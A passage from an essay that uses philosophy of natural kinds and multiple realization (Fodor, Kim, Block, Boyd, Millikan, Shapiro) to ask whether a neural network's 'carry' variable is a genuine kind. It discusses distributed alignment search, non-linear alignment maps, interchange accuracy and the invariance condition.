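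S(M) ⊆ S(P₁) ∩ S(P₂) ∩ … ∩ S(Pₙ).

The right-hand side is the set of powers that all the realizers share. A disjunction is then more than a list if the realizers it joins share enough powers.

Activations in one region might put a 1 at the front of the answer, add 1 to the next column of a longer sum, and make the network more likely to write out its working, while activations in another region have only the first two effects. Kim would say that the regions have different powers and so belong to different kinds. On the subset view, "carry = 1" has the two powers they share, and the third belongs only to the first type of realizer.

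This standard is attractive for high-level variables, which are supposed to leave things out. Applying it means measuring the same list of effects in every realizer class and checking that the shared effects include everything the high-level model predicts. James Woodward's interventionist criterion, which requires that it not matter how a value is realized, turns a similar idea into an experimental test.

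But overlap is easy to find. Jadeite and nephrite can both scratch glass, so even jade has some powers of its own on this view. More seriously, adding a realizer can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. If the activation for 5+5 has the effects of a non-carrying activation, then including it means that producing the leading 1 is no longer one of the powers of "carry = 1", and the remaining powers may not justify the name. Finding that the tested classes share certain powers also gives us no reason to expect an untested class to have them.

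### Clusters and copies

Richard Boyd's account of kinds does offer a reason. His main example is biological species. The members of a species share a cluster of properties, and the cluster stays together because some of the properties make others more likely, an underlying mechanism maintains them, or both. Boyd calls this homeostasis, the word biologists use for how a body keeps its temperature steady. A member can lack some of the properties, so Manx cats are still cats though they have no tails.

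To apply this to the carry, a researcher would look for several properties that usually occur together, such as a region of activation space, a set of earlier units that produce the activation, and effects on two different digits. The researcher would also need to find what keeps these properties together. One atypical activation, such as the one for 5+5, would not rule out a kind, just as a cat without a tail does not stop cats from being a kind. The main risk is that the cluster comes from the prompts. If every test sentence follows one template, many properties will occur together only because of that template.

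In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999), Millikan doubts that Boyd found what keeps a species together. She points out that he gives interbreeding a central role, although asexual species are stable too. She also finds it unclear how he meant to combine homeostasis with history, and her own answer relies on history.

Millikan holds that a kind can support a science only if there is a single reason why its members are alike. Members of a chemical kind are alike because of their inner structure, so a chemist who measures the boiling point of one pure sample of diethyl ether has measured it for all pure samples. Jade comprises two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, whose shared properties have different causes in each, so an inference from one to the other can be true only by luck.

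Members of other kinds are alike for a historical reason. They were copied from one another or from the same model, or they arose in response to the same surroundings. Millikan's example is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. These cars were all built from one plan, with the same materials and machines, so if some have fenders that rust long before the body does, you can expect the same of others. Copying is imperfect, so such generalizations have exceptions.

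Activations don't reproduce, but the weights that produce them play a role somewhat like the car factory's. Most language models apply the same weights at every position in the text, so the carries for two columns of a long sum can come from the same weights. That isn't enough, because the same weights also produce the activations that don't carry. The researcher also has to show that the same units, doing the same thing, produce the carry in each realizer class.

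The history of whole networks matters in the same way. If two networks began as copies and were then trained further in different ways, Millikan's standard gives some reason to project findings from one to the other. The reason is weaker if the networks were trained separately on the same text, because then they share only their surroundings.

However, a common origin doesn't guarantee common effects. In the altered version of the small same-or-different network, (0, 1) came from the same incoming weights as before but no longer had the same effect as (1, 0).

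### Training as a selecting process

Block and Millikan both discuss selection, and a network has been through something that looks like it. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error on some training examples, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. In its simplest form the error is an average,

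L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

where w stands for the weights, f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output for the i-th of N training inputs, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures how far apart they are. The formula contains no carry, and no other internal variable. Two networks with the same outputs on the training data have the same error, however differently they work inside.

Rosenberg (2001) makes a matching point about evolution in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*. He argues that any process that selects things by their effects cannot distinguish between different structures with identical effects. He thinks this makes it overwhelmingly probable that selection will leave realizers that differ in causally important ways. Millikan draws a related lesson from swimming. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with strikingly similar motions but use different bones and muscles.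 Selection explains why the motions are similar but gives no reason to expect the animals to be alike in other respects.

The small network shows what this can mean for a variable. Keep its first layer fixed, so that the inputs 1, 0 still give (1, 0) and the inputs 0, 1 still give (0, 1). Train only the two weights w₁ and w₂ that read these activations. The next unit receives

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are the two numbers in the activation. Now suppose that the training data never include the inputs 0, 1. The effect of w₂ on the error for any one example is

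∂ℓ/∂w₂ = (∂ℓ/∂s) × a₂.

But a₂ is 0 for every remaining input, so this is always 0 and training never moves w₂ from its starting value. Many training set-ups also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. In that case w₂ drifts towards 0, while w₁ stays large enough for the network to handle the remaining inputs. The result is close to the altered network, and the problem doesn't show up in its training record.

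So gradient descent can play the selecting role, but only for effects that change the error on the training data. It may often make realizers behave alike elsewhere as a by-product, because a weight usually takes part in processing many inputs, so an adjustment that helps with one carrying pair will often help with others. Weight decay also favours solutions with small weights, so structure has some influence on which solution training reaches. Still, Freeborn's hypothesis that networks tend to work by disconnected local components suggests that we shouldn't count on realizers behaving alike beyond the training data.

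Gradient descent also differs from evolution in an important way. Selection changes how common a species' inherited variants are, while gradient descent adjusts a single network. A regularity inside that network isn't necessarily there because training favoured it. Block similarly warns that people can easily invent a story in which evolution favoured some mental trait, and then another in which it favoured the opposite.

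Success in training gives a researcher some reason to expect uniform effects on the outputs scored during training, for inputs like the training inputs. For other effects or other inputs, the researcher needs a further reason, such as shared weights, or a direct test.

### Shapiro's dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro (2000) asked whether anything could be both multiply realized and the subject of laws. If the realizers of a higher-level property share the feature that produces its effects, as different eyes might all form images with a lens, then the property really has only one realizer, the shared feature, and we can reduce the property. If the realizers share no such feature, we have no reason to expect general laws about them. Either way, the special sciences seem to lose the independence that Fodor wanted for them.

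Rosenberg replies that evolution rarely leaves the realizers with a shared feature for long. Competitors keep responding to one another, which changes the problems organisms face, and eventually some organism performs an old function in a causally new way. Biologists might once have said that all genes consist of DNA, but they had to add RNA after retroviruses were discovered. Rosenberg counts prions as a further exception, since these proteins pass on their shape without nucleic acid. Any reduction to a shared feature is therefore temporary, and he expects the realizers of mental states to vary much more than those of genes.

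This deals with the claim that multiple realization is rare, but it makes the shortage of laws worse. Shapiro had suggested that categories like "eye" remain useful even without laws, because biologists can use them to decide which things to compare. Rosenberg thinks that isn't enough, because defenders of the special sciences wanted categories they could use to explain things, and Shapiro's only list things to be explained. He concludes that these defenders will need a new account of how a science can explain without laws.

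A network with frozen weights has no arms race, so its shared features won't disappear unless someone trains it further. The reductive side of the dilemma hardly threatens interpretability. If all 45 carrying activations have the same component along one direction, and later layers use that component, a researcher who finds it has found what interpretability researchers are looking for. In the small network with equal weights, the shared feature is the sum of the two numbers.

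Millikan distinguishes mechanisms that work on different principles from those that embody the same principle in different ways, and she thinks only a difference in principle makes for interesting multiple realization. By that test, the small network has one interesting realizer of "different", while a network that looks up some sums in a table and calculates others has two ways of carrying. A researcher who uses Shapiro's standard therefore has to find a shared feature and also show that the later layers use it. The activations involved in carrying are bound to have something in common, but it may have no effect on those layers.

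### Kinds for a purpose

The standards so far, with the possible exception of Block's, treat whether something is a kind as a fact about the world. Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, think Fodor went wrong here by assuming, without justification, that the categories in a science's laws are natural kinds. Physicists use ideal gases and frictionless planes in their laws, although neither exists. Todorović and Bregant prefer to speak of scientific kinds, which can be arbitrary without being unreal. They borrow Michael Devitt's example of a "grugru", defined as anything that is an acid, a river or a bachelor. The rivers in this arbitrary category still exist.

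Todorović and Bregant then reconsider Gresham's law, Fodor's own example. In the 1390s the Duchess of Brabant had coins minted that looked like those of her rival, the Count of Flanders, but contained slightly less metal. Anyone who could tell them apart could melt the heavier coins, recast them as lighter ones and keep the leftover metal. Nobody can do that with shells or cheques, so they conclude that the law almost certainly holds only for metal, and only under certain conditions. They see the law as a model that matches part of the world when those conditions hold, rather than as one law with countless realizers. On their view, it appears multiply realized only because people leave the conditions unstated.

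Their history is useful, but their conclusion about metal seems too strong. Loewer mentions a standard use of the law, which is to explain why Germans hoarded gold in the 1920s when the government issued large amounts of paper money. Only the good money was metal in that case. This at least suggests that the law depends on one currency being worth more than its face value, which doesn't require melting anything.

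If kinds can be arbitrary, "carry" and "grugru" are both acceptable categories, and we still need to know why only one is worth using. Todorović and Bregant can answer that a model has to match the world under stated conditions, which comes close to requiring successful prediction again. Their most useful demand is that the conditions be stated. Anyone making a claim about the carry should specify which number formats and lengths of sum it covers. An easy mistake is to exclude each failure from that range after discovering it, until the claim covers only the cases that worked.

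### Where the standards disagree

In the network where separate groups of later units read the carry for the 28 pairs and for the 17, separate earlier units might also produce the two sets of activations. Fodor could still keep "carry = 1" as a single kind. So could Clapp, because the two classes share the power that matters. Boyd and Millikan would probably split it, since no common mechanism or origin connects the classes. Block would call it a kind for the leading digit, if training scored that digit for both classes, but perhaps not for anything else. Godman would ask whether it predicts anything besides the leading digit.

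A different network could reverse the pattern. Suppose the same units compute a carry at two positions in the text, but later layers use it at only one of them. Millikan has good reason to group the two activations together because they have a common origin, but Clapp has none if we are interested only in effects on the answer.

Block's standard is the best starting point for most interpretability work. People want high-level variables so that they can predict what a network will do, and his standard requires them to state which effect they are predicting and which cases their evidence covers. It does little to explain why the effect should hold in other cases, but a mechanism, a common origin or a shared feature helps explain this. A researcher who finds that two realizer classes use the same weights has a better reason to project to a third class that also uses them than one who has only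 a high score.

| Standard | Required evidence | Typical way of going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A generalization that survives new realizers (Fodor) | The prediction holds in every realizer class, including new ones | Treating a true summary of unrelated mechanisms as a reason to expect more of the same |
| Projection by degree, for a named effect (Block) | Results from one class predict results from another for that effect | Calling the variable a kind without naming the effect |
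| Several unobvious predictions (Godman) | The variable predicts effects beyond the one used to pick it out | Counting one effect several times under different descriptions |
| Overlapping powers (Clapp) | Every class has the effects that the high-level model predicts | Assuming that an untested class shares the overlap |
| A cluster with a mechanism (Boyd) | Several properties occur together, and something identifiable keeps them together | Mistaking a pattern in the prompts for a mechanism in the network |
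| A common history (Millikan) | The same units and weights, or copies of them, produce the realizers | Assuming that a common origin guarantees common effects |
| A shared causal feature (Shapiro) | All realizers have one lower-level feature, and later layers use it | Finding a shared feature that later layers ignore |
| A model for stated conditions (Todorović and Bregant) | The model's predictions hold throughout a range fixed in advance | Narrowing the range after each failure |

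## Defining the variable and finding its realizers

After choosing a standard, a researcher has to specify what "carry = 1" means in a particular network. Labelling activations by their inputs gives a realizer set, but it doesn't show which part of an activation to swap to change the carry without changing the last digit. To find that part, the researcher needs an alignment map, which rewrites each activation in new coordinates so that a few of them hold the carry and the others hold everything else. The map has to be reversible so that the researcher can turn the altered coordinates back into an activation that the rest of the network can process.

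Before seeing any scores, the researcher should choose the layer and position, the type of alignment map, how many coordinates the variable gets, and which inputs to hold back for testing. Otherwise, the researcher can blame each failure on the wrong layer or too few coordinates and keep adjusting until the score looks good.

### How the map affects what looks disjunctive

Many interpretability methods use linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) names three (principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and rotation-based alignment search) that all compute the value of a feature by projecting an activation onto a line. That means multiplying each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

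w·a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d.

Activations with the same total form a flat slice of activation space. For example, if an activation consists of two numbers and both weights are 1, then (3, −2) and (−2, 3) differ in both coordinates but lie on the same straight line, because both total 1. The two realizers of "different" in the small same-or-different network also lie on one such line. If "carry = 1" means that the total exceeds some threshold, all its realizers lie on one side of a flat boundary.

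Other realizer sets don't fit this pattern. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for carrying pairs without a nine, −1 for carrying pairs with a nine, and 0 for pairs that don't carry. No threshold puts 1 and −1 on one side and 0 on the other, so the researcher sees two separate classes. But if the map squares the number first, every carrying pair gets a 1 and the division disappears. Squaring is justified if later layers do something equivalent, such as responding to the number's size but not its sign. If they don't, the squared value is only shorthand for a list of realizers, which is what Kim suspected "pain" to be.

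Realizers can also be in different places. A network might hold the carry at the equals sign for some sums and at the second digit for others. A map that covers only the equals sign would make the second group look like failures.

### Distributed alignment search

Researchers seldom know the right coordinates in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to learn them, called distributed alignment search. For the carry, it would work like this:

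1. Choose a layer, a position and a number of coordinates, k. Start with any rotation R, which turns activation space without stretching it.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, such as 2+4 and 7+8, and rotate both activations.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate back, let the network finish, and compare its output with the simple model's answer, 16.
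5. Use gradient descent to adjust R so that the output moves towards that answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat with many pairs, then score the final rotation by its interchange accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network that computes "and" to show why rotation can matter. Each of its two inputs is 1 for true or 0 for false. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers, and outputs "true" if the sum is more than 1.8.

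| Inputs | Activation | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |
| false, true | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |

If the second row is the base and the first is the source, swapping only the first input should change the answer to "true". But swapping the first number of the activation gives (0.60, 0.94), which totals 1.54, so the network still answers "false". If you undo the rotation first, each coordinate holds exactly one input. Swapping the first coordinate then produces the activation for "true, true", and the network correctly answers "true". The network therefore has a variable for the first input, spread across both neurons.

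Their main experiment used a harder version of the same-or-different task, known as hierarchical equality. Each of the four objects is a list of random numbers, and the trained network made no mistakes on objects it had never seen. The simple model has one variable for each pair. These are the interchange accuracies for a network with 16 neurons in each layer and 8 rotated coordinates for each variable, where guessing would score about 0.5:

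| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neuron-aligned map closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

In the first layer, a rotated subspace matched the two variables perfectly, while no group of neurons that Geiger and colleagues tried came close. However, they tried only runs of neighbouring neurons and missed the neuron-aligned map that scored 0.73. The scores also come from the same swaps that trained the rotation, so they measure how well it fits those swaps rather than how well it predicts new ones.

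The search failed when the simple model's variable was instead the identity of the first object, with the learned rotation scoring 0.52, about chance. Geiger and colleagues also used a second rotation to look for the first object's identity inside the subspace that held "the first pair match", and again did no better than chance. This suggests that the subspace holds the relation between the objects but not their identities.

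The same check gave a different result for BERT, an older language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ by one word, such as "in a taxi" in the first and "in a car" in the second. A subspace of 256 coordinates matched the variable "the first word entails the second" perfectly. But a second rotation split that subspace into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an accuracy of 0.98. So the subspace represented the two words separately rather than a single entailment variable.

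This case shows that a linear map, too, can hide a list of separate realizers. When a variable takes up several coordinates, its realizers can form many separate clumps inside the subspace, here one for each pair of words. A perfect score shows that swapping the subspace has the predicted results on the test inputs, but not that the realizers of "entails" have anything else in common.

### When the map does the work

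Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights, which performed no better than chance on the task. In small networks the search's score also stayed at chance, but it rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as evidence that the method can't create entirely new behaviour from random structure. The higher scores are also a reason for caution, because they didn't reflect anything the networks had learned.

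Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if alignment maps don't have to be linear. They proved that for any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, some reversible map makes the two agree on every swap that inputs can produce, if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Two different inputs never lead to the same activation at any layer.
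- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these assumptions reasonable. They show that, before training and ignoring rounding, the second almost surely holds for transformers, the usual architecture for language models. They accept that the third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

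In outline, the proof works because the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can compute the carry and store it in one coordinate, and store everything else in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the map can send the new combination of coordinates to an activation that leads to the required answer, which exists by the third assumption. The realizers of "carry = 1" under such a map need not have any more in common than the members of the grue-like value G.

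A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone can find them. Geiger and colleagues find this reassuring in their paper on computational explanation, and write that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult, even with multi-layered reversible networks as maps. But that describes only part of the results. On hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues found that rotations did much worse in the third layer, as before, but a ten-layer reversible network scored close to 100% in all three layers. With the most complex maps, they also got over 80% on networks with random weights. The maps failed, with scores around 50%, for the algorithm that copies the first object and leaves the rest of the work to the last step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for this algorithm, since the object's identity seems to be present in the activations.

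They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The variable was whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly in untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they don't solve the task. In another experiment, the score fell sharply when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

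Even a sensible restriction on maps may allow more than one explanation. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can match one network, and that one algorithm can match different subspaces of the same network. The second result is more of a problem for judging kinds, because if "carry" fits two subspaces, then "carry = 1" has two realizer sets, and one might be uniform while the other is mixed. Any judgment about whether the carry is a kind therefore has to specify the map it applies to.

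### Ways to restrict the map

Researchers usually require the map to be linear, reasoning that if a weighted sum can recover some information from an activation, later layers can probably use that information easily. The Pythia results give this reasoning some support. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, and the scores of linear maps roughly followed its progress, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly perfectly from the start.

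But linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that a linear map can join a direction that merely tells inputs apart to an unrelated direction that changes the answer. They looked for a carry in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Rotations failed to find one, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to succeed. When they deleted the two dimensions that this map had picked out, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it evidently did not need them much. (Models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.)

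Requiring linearity has the opposite drawback, since it would miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. In the paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody knew of a causal variable with a non-linear realization in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues refer in *Parasite Features* to growing evidence of non-linear encoding, but the best-known findings don't clearly supply such a case. Csordás and colleagues found non-linear representations that look like the layers of an onion, but in small networks trained only to repeat sequences. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but the circle lies in a flat plane, so a rotation can isolate the whole plane and its values can be swapped. Other researchers have recovered sentence structure better with non-linear tools than with linear ones,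 but this doesn't establish that the model uses that structure.

More recently, *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found curved regions for concepts in language models and matched them between layers, but a match isn't evidence that the model uses either region in its computation. So the statement by Geiger and colleagues probably still holds. That is only weak evidence that non-linear variables are rare, because most searches for causal variables have used linear maps.

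A researcher could instead allow any map but prefer simple ones. In the largest Pythia model, only the eight-layer map scored perfectly throughout training, but maps with one or two layers eventually reached a perfect score. The complexity a map needs therefore seems to reflect something about what the model has learned. But nobody knows how to weigh accuracy against complexity, such as whether a two-layer map that scores 99% is better than a rotation that scores 90%. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They note that researchers never settled the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from activations.

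Another proposal is to admit only maps that pick out natural parts of the network, or only maps that agree with an independent theory of what its states represent. Geiger and colleagues mention both restrictions and point out that they need support beyond successful interventions. The naturalness restriction has a worse problem here, because we want to know whether "carry = 1" is a natural kind, and admitting only natural maps assumes part of the answer.

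Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalization, the requirement that a map keep working on inputs unlike those used to fit it. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one that gives prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Requiring generalization fits well with Block's standard, but someone has to decide which inputs are different enough. An ordinary test set isn't enough, because the maps for untrained Pythia models got perfect scores on sentences not used to fit them, and the problem appeared only when the sentences contained new names. A failure is also ambiguous, since the map may have overfitted or the network may represent the new cases differently.

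A rotation is a sensible first choice for most work, with generalization as the main check. Researchers should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, since a high score there means the map can succeed without anything the network has learned. If they then move to a non-linear map, they should report how much the score improved and how much more complex the map had to be.

### Searching for realizer classes

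With a map in place, the researcher can run many inputs through the network, collect the activations that realize each value, and look for divisions among them. The easiest way is to group inputs by how the value arises. Digit pairs that produce a carry could be grouped by whether they include a nine, or by whether they total exactly 10 or more than 10. Sums written in words could form another group, and columns in the middle of a long sum another. For the sentence about Mary and John, inputs whose subject is "John" could be grouped by whether John is the first or second person named. This method finds only divisions that someone has thought of, and the network may divide the cases differently.

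Clustering can find other realizers. A computer groups activations that lie close together, and the researcher then looks at what the inputs in each cluster have in common. Doing this twice is useful, once with whole activations and once with only the coordinates that the map assigns to the variable, because classes that are distinct in the first may merge in the second. Clusters are only candidates, since later layers may ignore the distance between them. Clustering can also miss realizers. In the typical model in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, only about 45% of tokens (words or pieces of words) fell in any concept region, and the method counted the rest as noise. Discarding that noise may remove the unusual realizers.

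The search should also cover several layers and positions. If swaps at the equals sign fail for one group of sums, the researcher can search elsewhere using only that group. A negative result applies only to the type of map used. On the hierarchical equality task, the equality variables seemed to be gone by the third layer when the search used rotations, but non-linear maps found them there. Some comparison methods are similarly coarse. *Beyond Linear Concepts* reports that one linear measure showed two clear blocks of layers in a model but no finer detail from layer 6 to layer 36, where non-linear measures did better.

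In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the results of swaps to group inputs into classes. They keep only inputs that the network handles correctly, choose a candidate map, and test swaps in both directions between pairs of inputs. Two inputs are connected if both swaps give the predicted result. They then look for a group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

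The simplest example is a small language model trained on a logic puzzle with three conditions, each true half the time. The answer is "true" if the first two conditions both hold or if the third does. At one place in the network, a map for the answer had an interchange accuracy of about 0.78, which is hard to interpret by itself. The procedure split the inputs into those where the first two conditions both hold and all the others. Swaps nearly always worked within each group but often failed between groups.

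We can work out why if we suppose that this place holds only the third condition and that the conditions are independent. The first two both hold for 1/4 of inputs. A base and a source therefore come from the same group with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 10/16, and those swaps always give the predicted answer. The other 6/16 of swaps cross between groups and succeed half the time. The expected score is

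10/16 + (6/16 × 1/2) = 13/16 ≈ 0.81,

which is close to what Li and colleagues measured. The map was never really a map for the answer. It tracked the third condition, which gives the right answer whenever the first two don't both hold. Li and colleagues added a variable for "the first two both hold" to the simple model and repeated the procedure, which led them to the first condition as the next missing variable.

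This method can mislead in two ways when it is used to judge a kind. It leaves out inputs that the network gets wrong, so if the network fails on 5+5, that exception never shows up. And because the groups are formed from swap results, swaps within a group are guaranteed to work for the inputs that formed it. In the logic puzzle, the classifiers could sort inputs they hadn't seen, which suggests that the division was real. But to learn whether a group behaves uniformly, a researcher still has to run new swaps on inputs that weren't used to define it.

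## Testing whether realizers have the same effects

A researcher can use new swaps to show that a group of realizers behaves uniformly only after deciding what counts as the same behaviour. Kim's requirement that members of a kind have similar causal powers doesn't settle this, because two different activations will usually differ in some effect, even if only in the fifth decimal place of a probability. The invariance condition replaces "similar causal powers" with something measurable.

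### The invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, state the condition for causal models in general. Take two complete states of the low-level model, v₁ and v₂, and let τ translate low-level states into high-level ones. For each high-level variable i, let fᵢ be the low-level mechanism that produces the corresponding part of the system, and let τᵢ translate what it produces. Finally, let u stand for background factors that the model doesn't explain. The condition is

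if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τᵢ(fᵢ(v₁, u)) = τᵢ(fᵢ(v₂, u)) for every i and every u.

In words, two states with the same high-level description must have consequences with the same high-level description.

A simpler version is enough for a single variable in a network. As before, *a* is the activation at the place we are studying, *c* is everything else the later layers receive, and *f*(*a*, *c*) is the output. If π(*a*) = π(*a′*), then

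τ(*f*(*a*, *c*)) = τ(*f*(*a′*, *c*)) for every *c*.

For example, 7+8 and 9+8 both carry, so pasting the carry from either into 2+4 should give 16, and pasting it into 3+4 should give 17. The condition must hold for every *c*, which makes it stricter than a comparison of success rates. Two realizers could each give the predicted answer in 90% of bases and still violate the condition if they fail in different bases.

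This makes Kim's demand testable, but only relative to a chosen high-level model. The only causal powers that count are effects on that model's variables, and those effects have to match only after translation. If the carrying activations in one region also make the network more likely to write out its working, that doesn't violate the condition unless the high-level model has a variable for it. Leaving variables out therefore makes the condition easier to satisfy. If the high-level model's only output were "the network answers with a number", almost any two activations could count as realizers of one value.

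Kim also requires that evidence about some members of a kind bear on the rest. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee this, because one group of later units could read the carry for pairs with a nine and another group for pairs without one.

Xia and Bareinboim proved that a fully consistent high-level model exists if and only if the condition holds, either for the low-level model itself or for another one that gives the same probabilities for every observation, intervention and counterfactual. It can't exist otherwise, because two realizers of one value would have different effects, and a high-level model can record only one effect for each value.

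### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines give the standard example of such a conflict in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. They imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it, without knowing that cholesterol comes in two forms, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Different diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with them give conflicting results.

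The table gives the made-up probabilities from two versions of their example. Disease 1 is another illness, which depends only on HDL.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Heart disease, version 1 | Heart disease, version 2 | Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

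In version 1, "medium" has two realizers, and the probability of heart disease is 0.1 with one and 0.8 with the other. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting someone's total to medium could help or harm them. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation like this ambiguous. A careful researcher could report both numbers, put probabilities on the two mixtures, or say "can't tell". Reporting only one number would be misleading, but Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomized trial would do just that, and its results wouldn't show that they depended on how the trial changed the total. A swap experiment that takes all its sources from one sentence template has the same problem.

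In version 2, both mixtures give 0.3, so the effect of medium cholesterol on heart disease is determinate. Its effect on Disease 1 is still ambiguous (0.9 or 0.2). So the same two realizers satisfy the condition if the high-level model contains only heart disease, but violate it if the model also contains Disease 1.

Spirtes and Scheines also notice that version 2 depends on a coincidence. The causal structure doesn't require the two mixtures to give the same probability, and a small change to either probability would make them differ. Faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference, rules out such coincidences, so they had to modify it to allow for this case. Exact equality should be just as unusual between two realizer classes in a trained network, unless training pushed their effects together. The high-level model usually describes outputs coarsely, which helps because two activations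 can both lead to 16 even if the network gives that answer a probability of 0.97 with one and 0.91 with the other.

Sometimes a different grouping satisfies the condition. In the version used by Xia and Bareinboim, HDL and LDL are each 0 or 1, and the probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, and 0.1 otherwise. Adding HDL and LDL gives the dangerous mixture and a safe one the same total. Subtracting HDL from LDL gives 1 for the dangerous mixture, −1 for the opposite one, and 0 when the two are equal, so each value has a single effect. But in version 1 of the older example, the four combinations have four different effects on heart disease, so no grouping that merges any of them would work.

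### Fixing the value and changing the realizer

In *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, Woodward arrives at much the same requirement by asking when a few upper-level variables can replace many lower-level ones that all affect some outcome. He requires that, once interventions have fixed the upper-level values, any further intervention on the lower-level variables that is consistent with those values should leave the outcome unchanged. He calls this conditional irrelevance.

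To test this, the researcher pastes the carry from 7+8 into 2+4, then replaces it with the carry from 9+8, 5+5 and as many other carrying pairs as possible, and checks that the answer is still 16. The details of the activation should be irrelevant only once the carry is fixed. Replacing the carry from 7+8 with the one from 1+2, which is 0, should change the answer to 6.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, uses conditional irrelevance to argue that some true causal claims are more useful in explanations than others. "The activation for 7+8 put the 1 in front of the 6" and "a carry put the 1 in front of the 6" may both be true. If conditional irrelevance holds, the claim about the carry omits nothing that would have changed the answer, and it also covers the other 44 pairs.

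However, a place in the network can also pass this test if later layers ignore its activation, because replacing one carrying activation with another then never changes the answer. The researcher therefore also needs to make swaps that change the carry from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and check that the answer changes as predicted.

### The equality network with other inputs

The small same-or-different network can satisfy the condition for one range of inputs and violate it for another. So far its inputs have been 0 or 1, but Geiger and colleagues define its units over all real numbers, so we can work out what it does with other inputs.

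The difference within the first pair is a = |x₁ − x₂|, and the difference within the second is b = |x₃ − x₄|. The activation for the first pair is (a, 0) if x₁ is larger and (0, a) if x₂ is larger. The realizers of "different" therefore form two separate rays, one along each axis, while "same" has the single realizer (0, 0).

The next layer has four units. Each of them gives equal weight to the two numbers in the activation, so it depends only on their sum, which is a on either ray. The second pair works the same way. The four units compute

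max(a − b, 0),  max(b − a, 0),  a,  b.

The output unit adds the first two numbers, which together make |a − b|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

s = |a − b| − 0.99(a + b).

If s is 0 or less, the network answers that the two pairs match, meaning that both are "same" or both are "different". Otherwise it answers that they don't. (The preprint prints the last two output weights as 0.99, apparently without their minus signs. With plus signs, two pairs that each differ by 1 would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer that they don't match. The formula for the larger version of the network, in *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, subtracts the corresponding terms.)

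| First pair's activation | b | s | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | match | match |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 0.01 | no match | no match |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | −1.98 | match | match |
| (200, 0) or (0, 200) | 1 | 0.01 | no match | match |

The activations (a, 0) and (0, a) have exactly the same effect for every a, though someone who plotted them would see two rays at right angles and might suspect a case like jade.

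The harmful difference is between activations on the same ray. Both (1, 0) and (200, 0) realize "different", but when the second pair differs by 1, the network answers correctly with the former and wrongly with the latter. If a is larger than b, the formula becomes

s = (a − b) − 0.99(a + b) = 0.01a − 1.99b,

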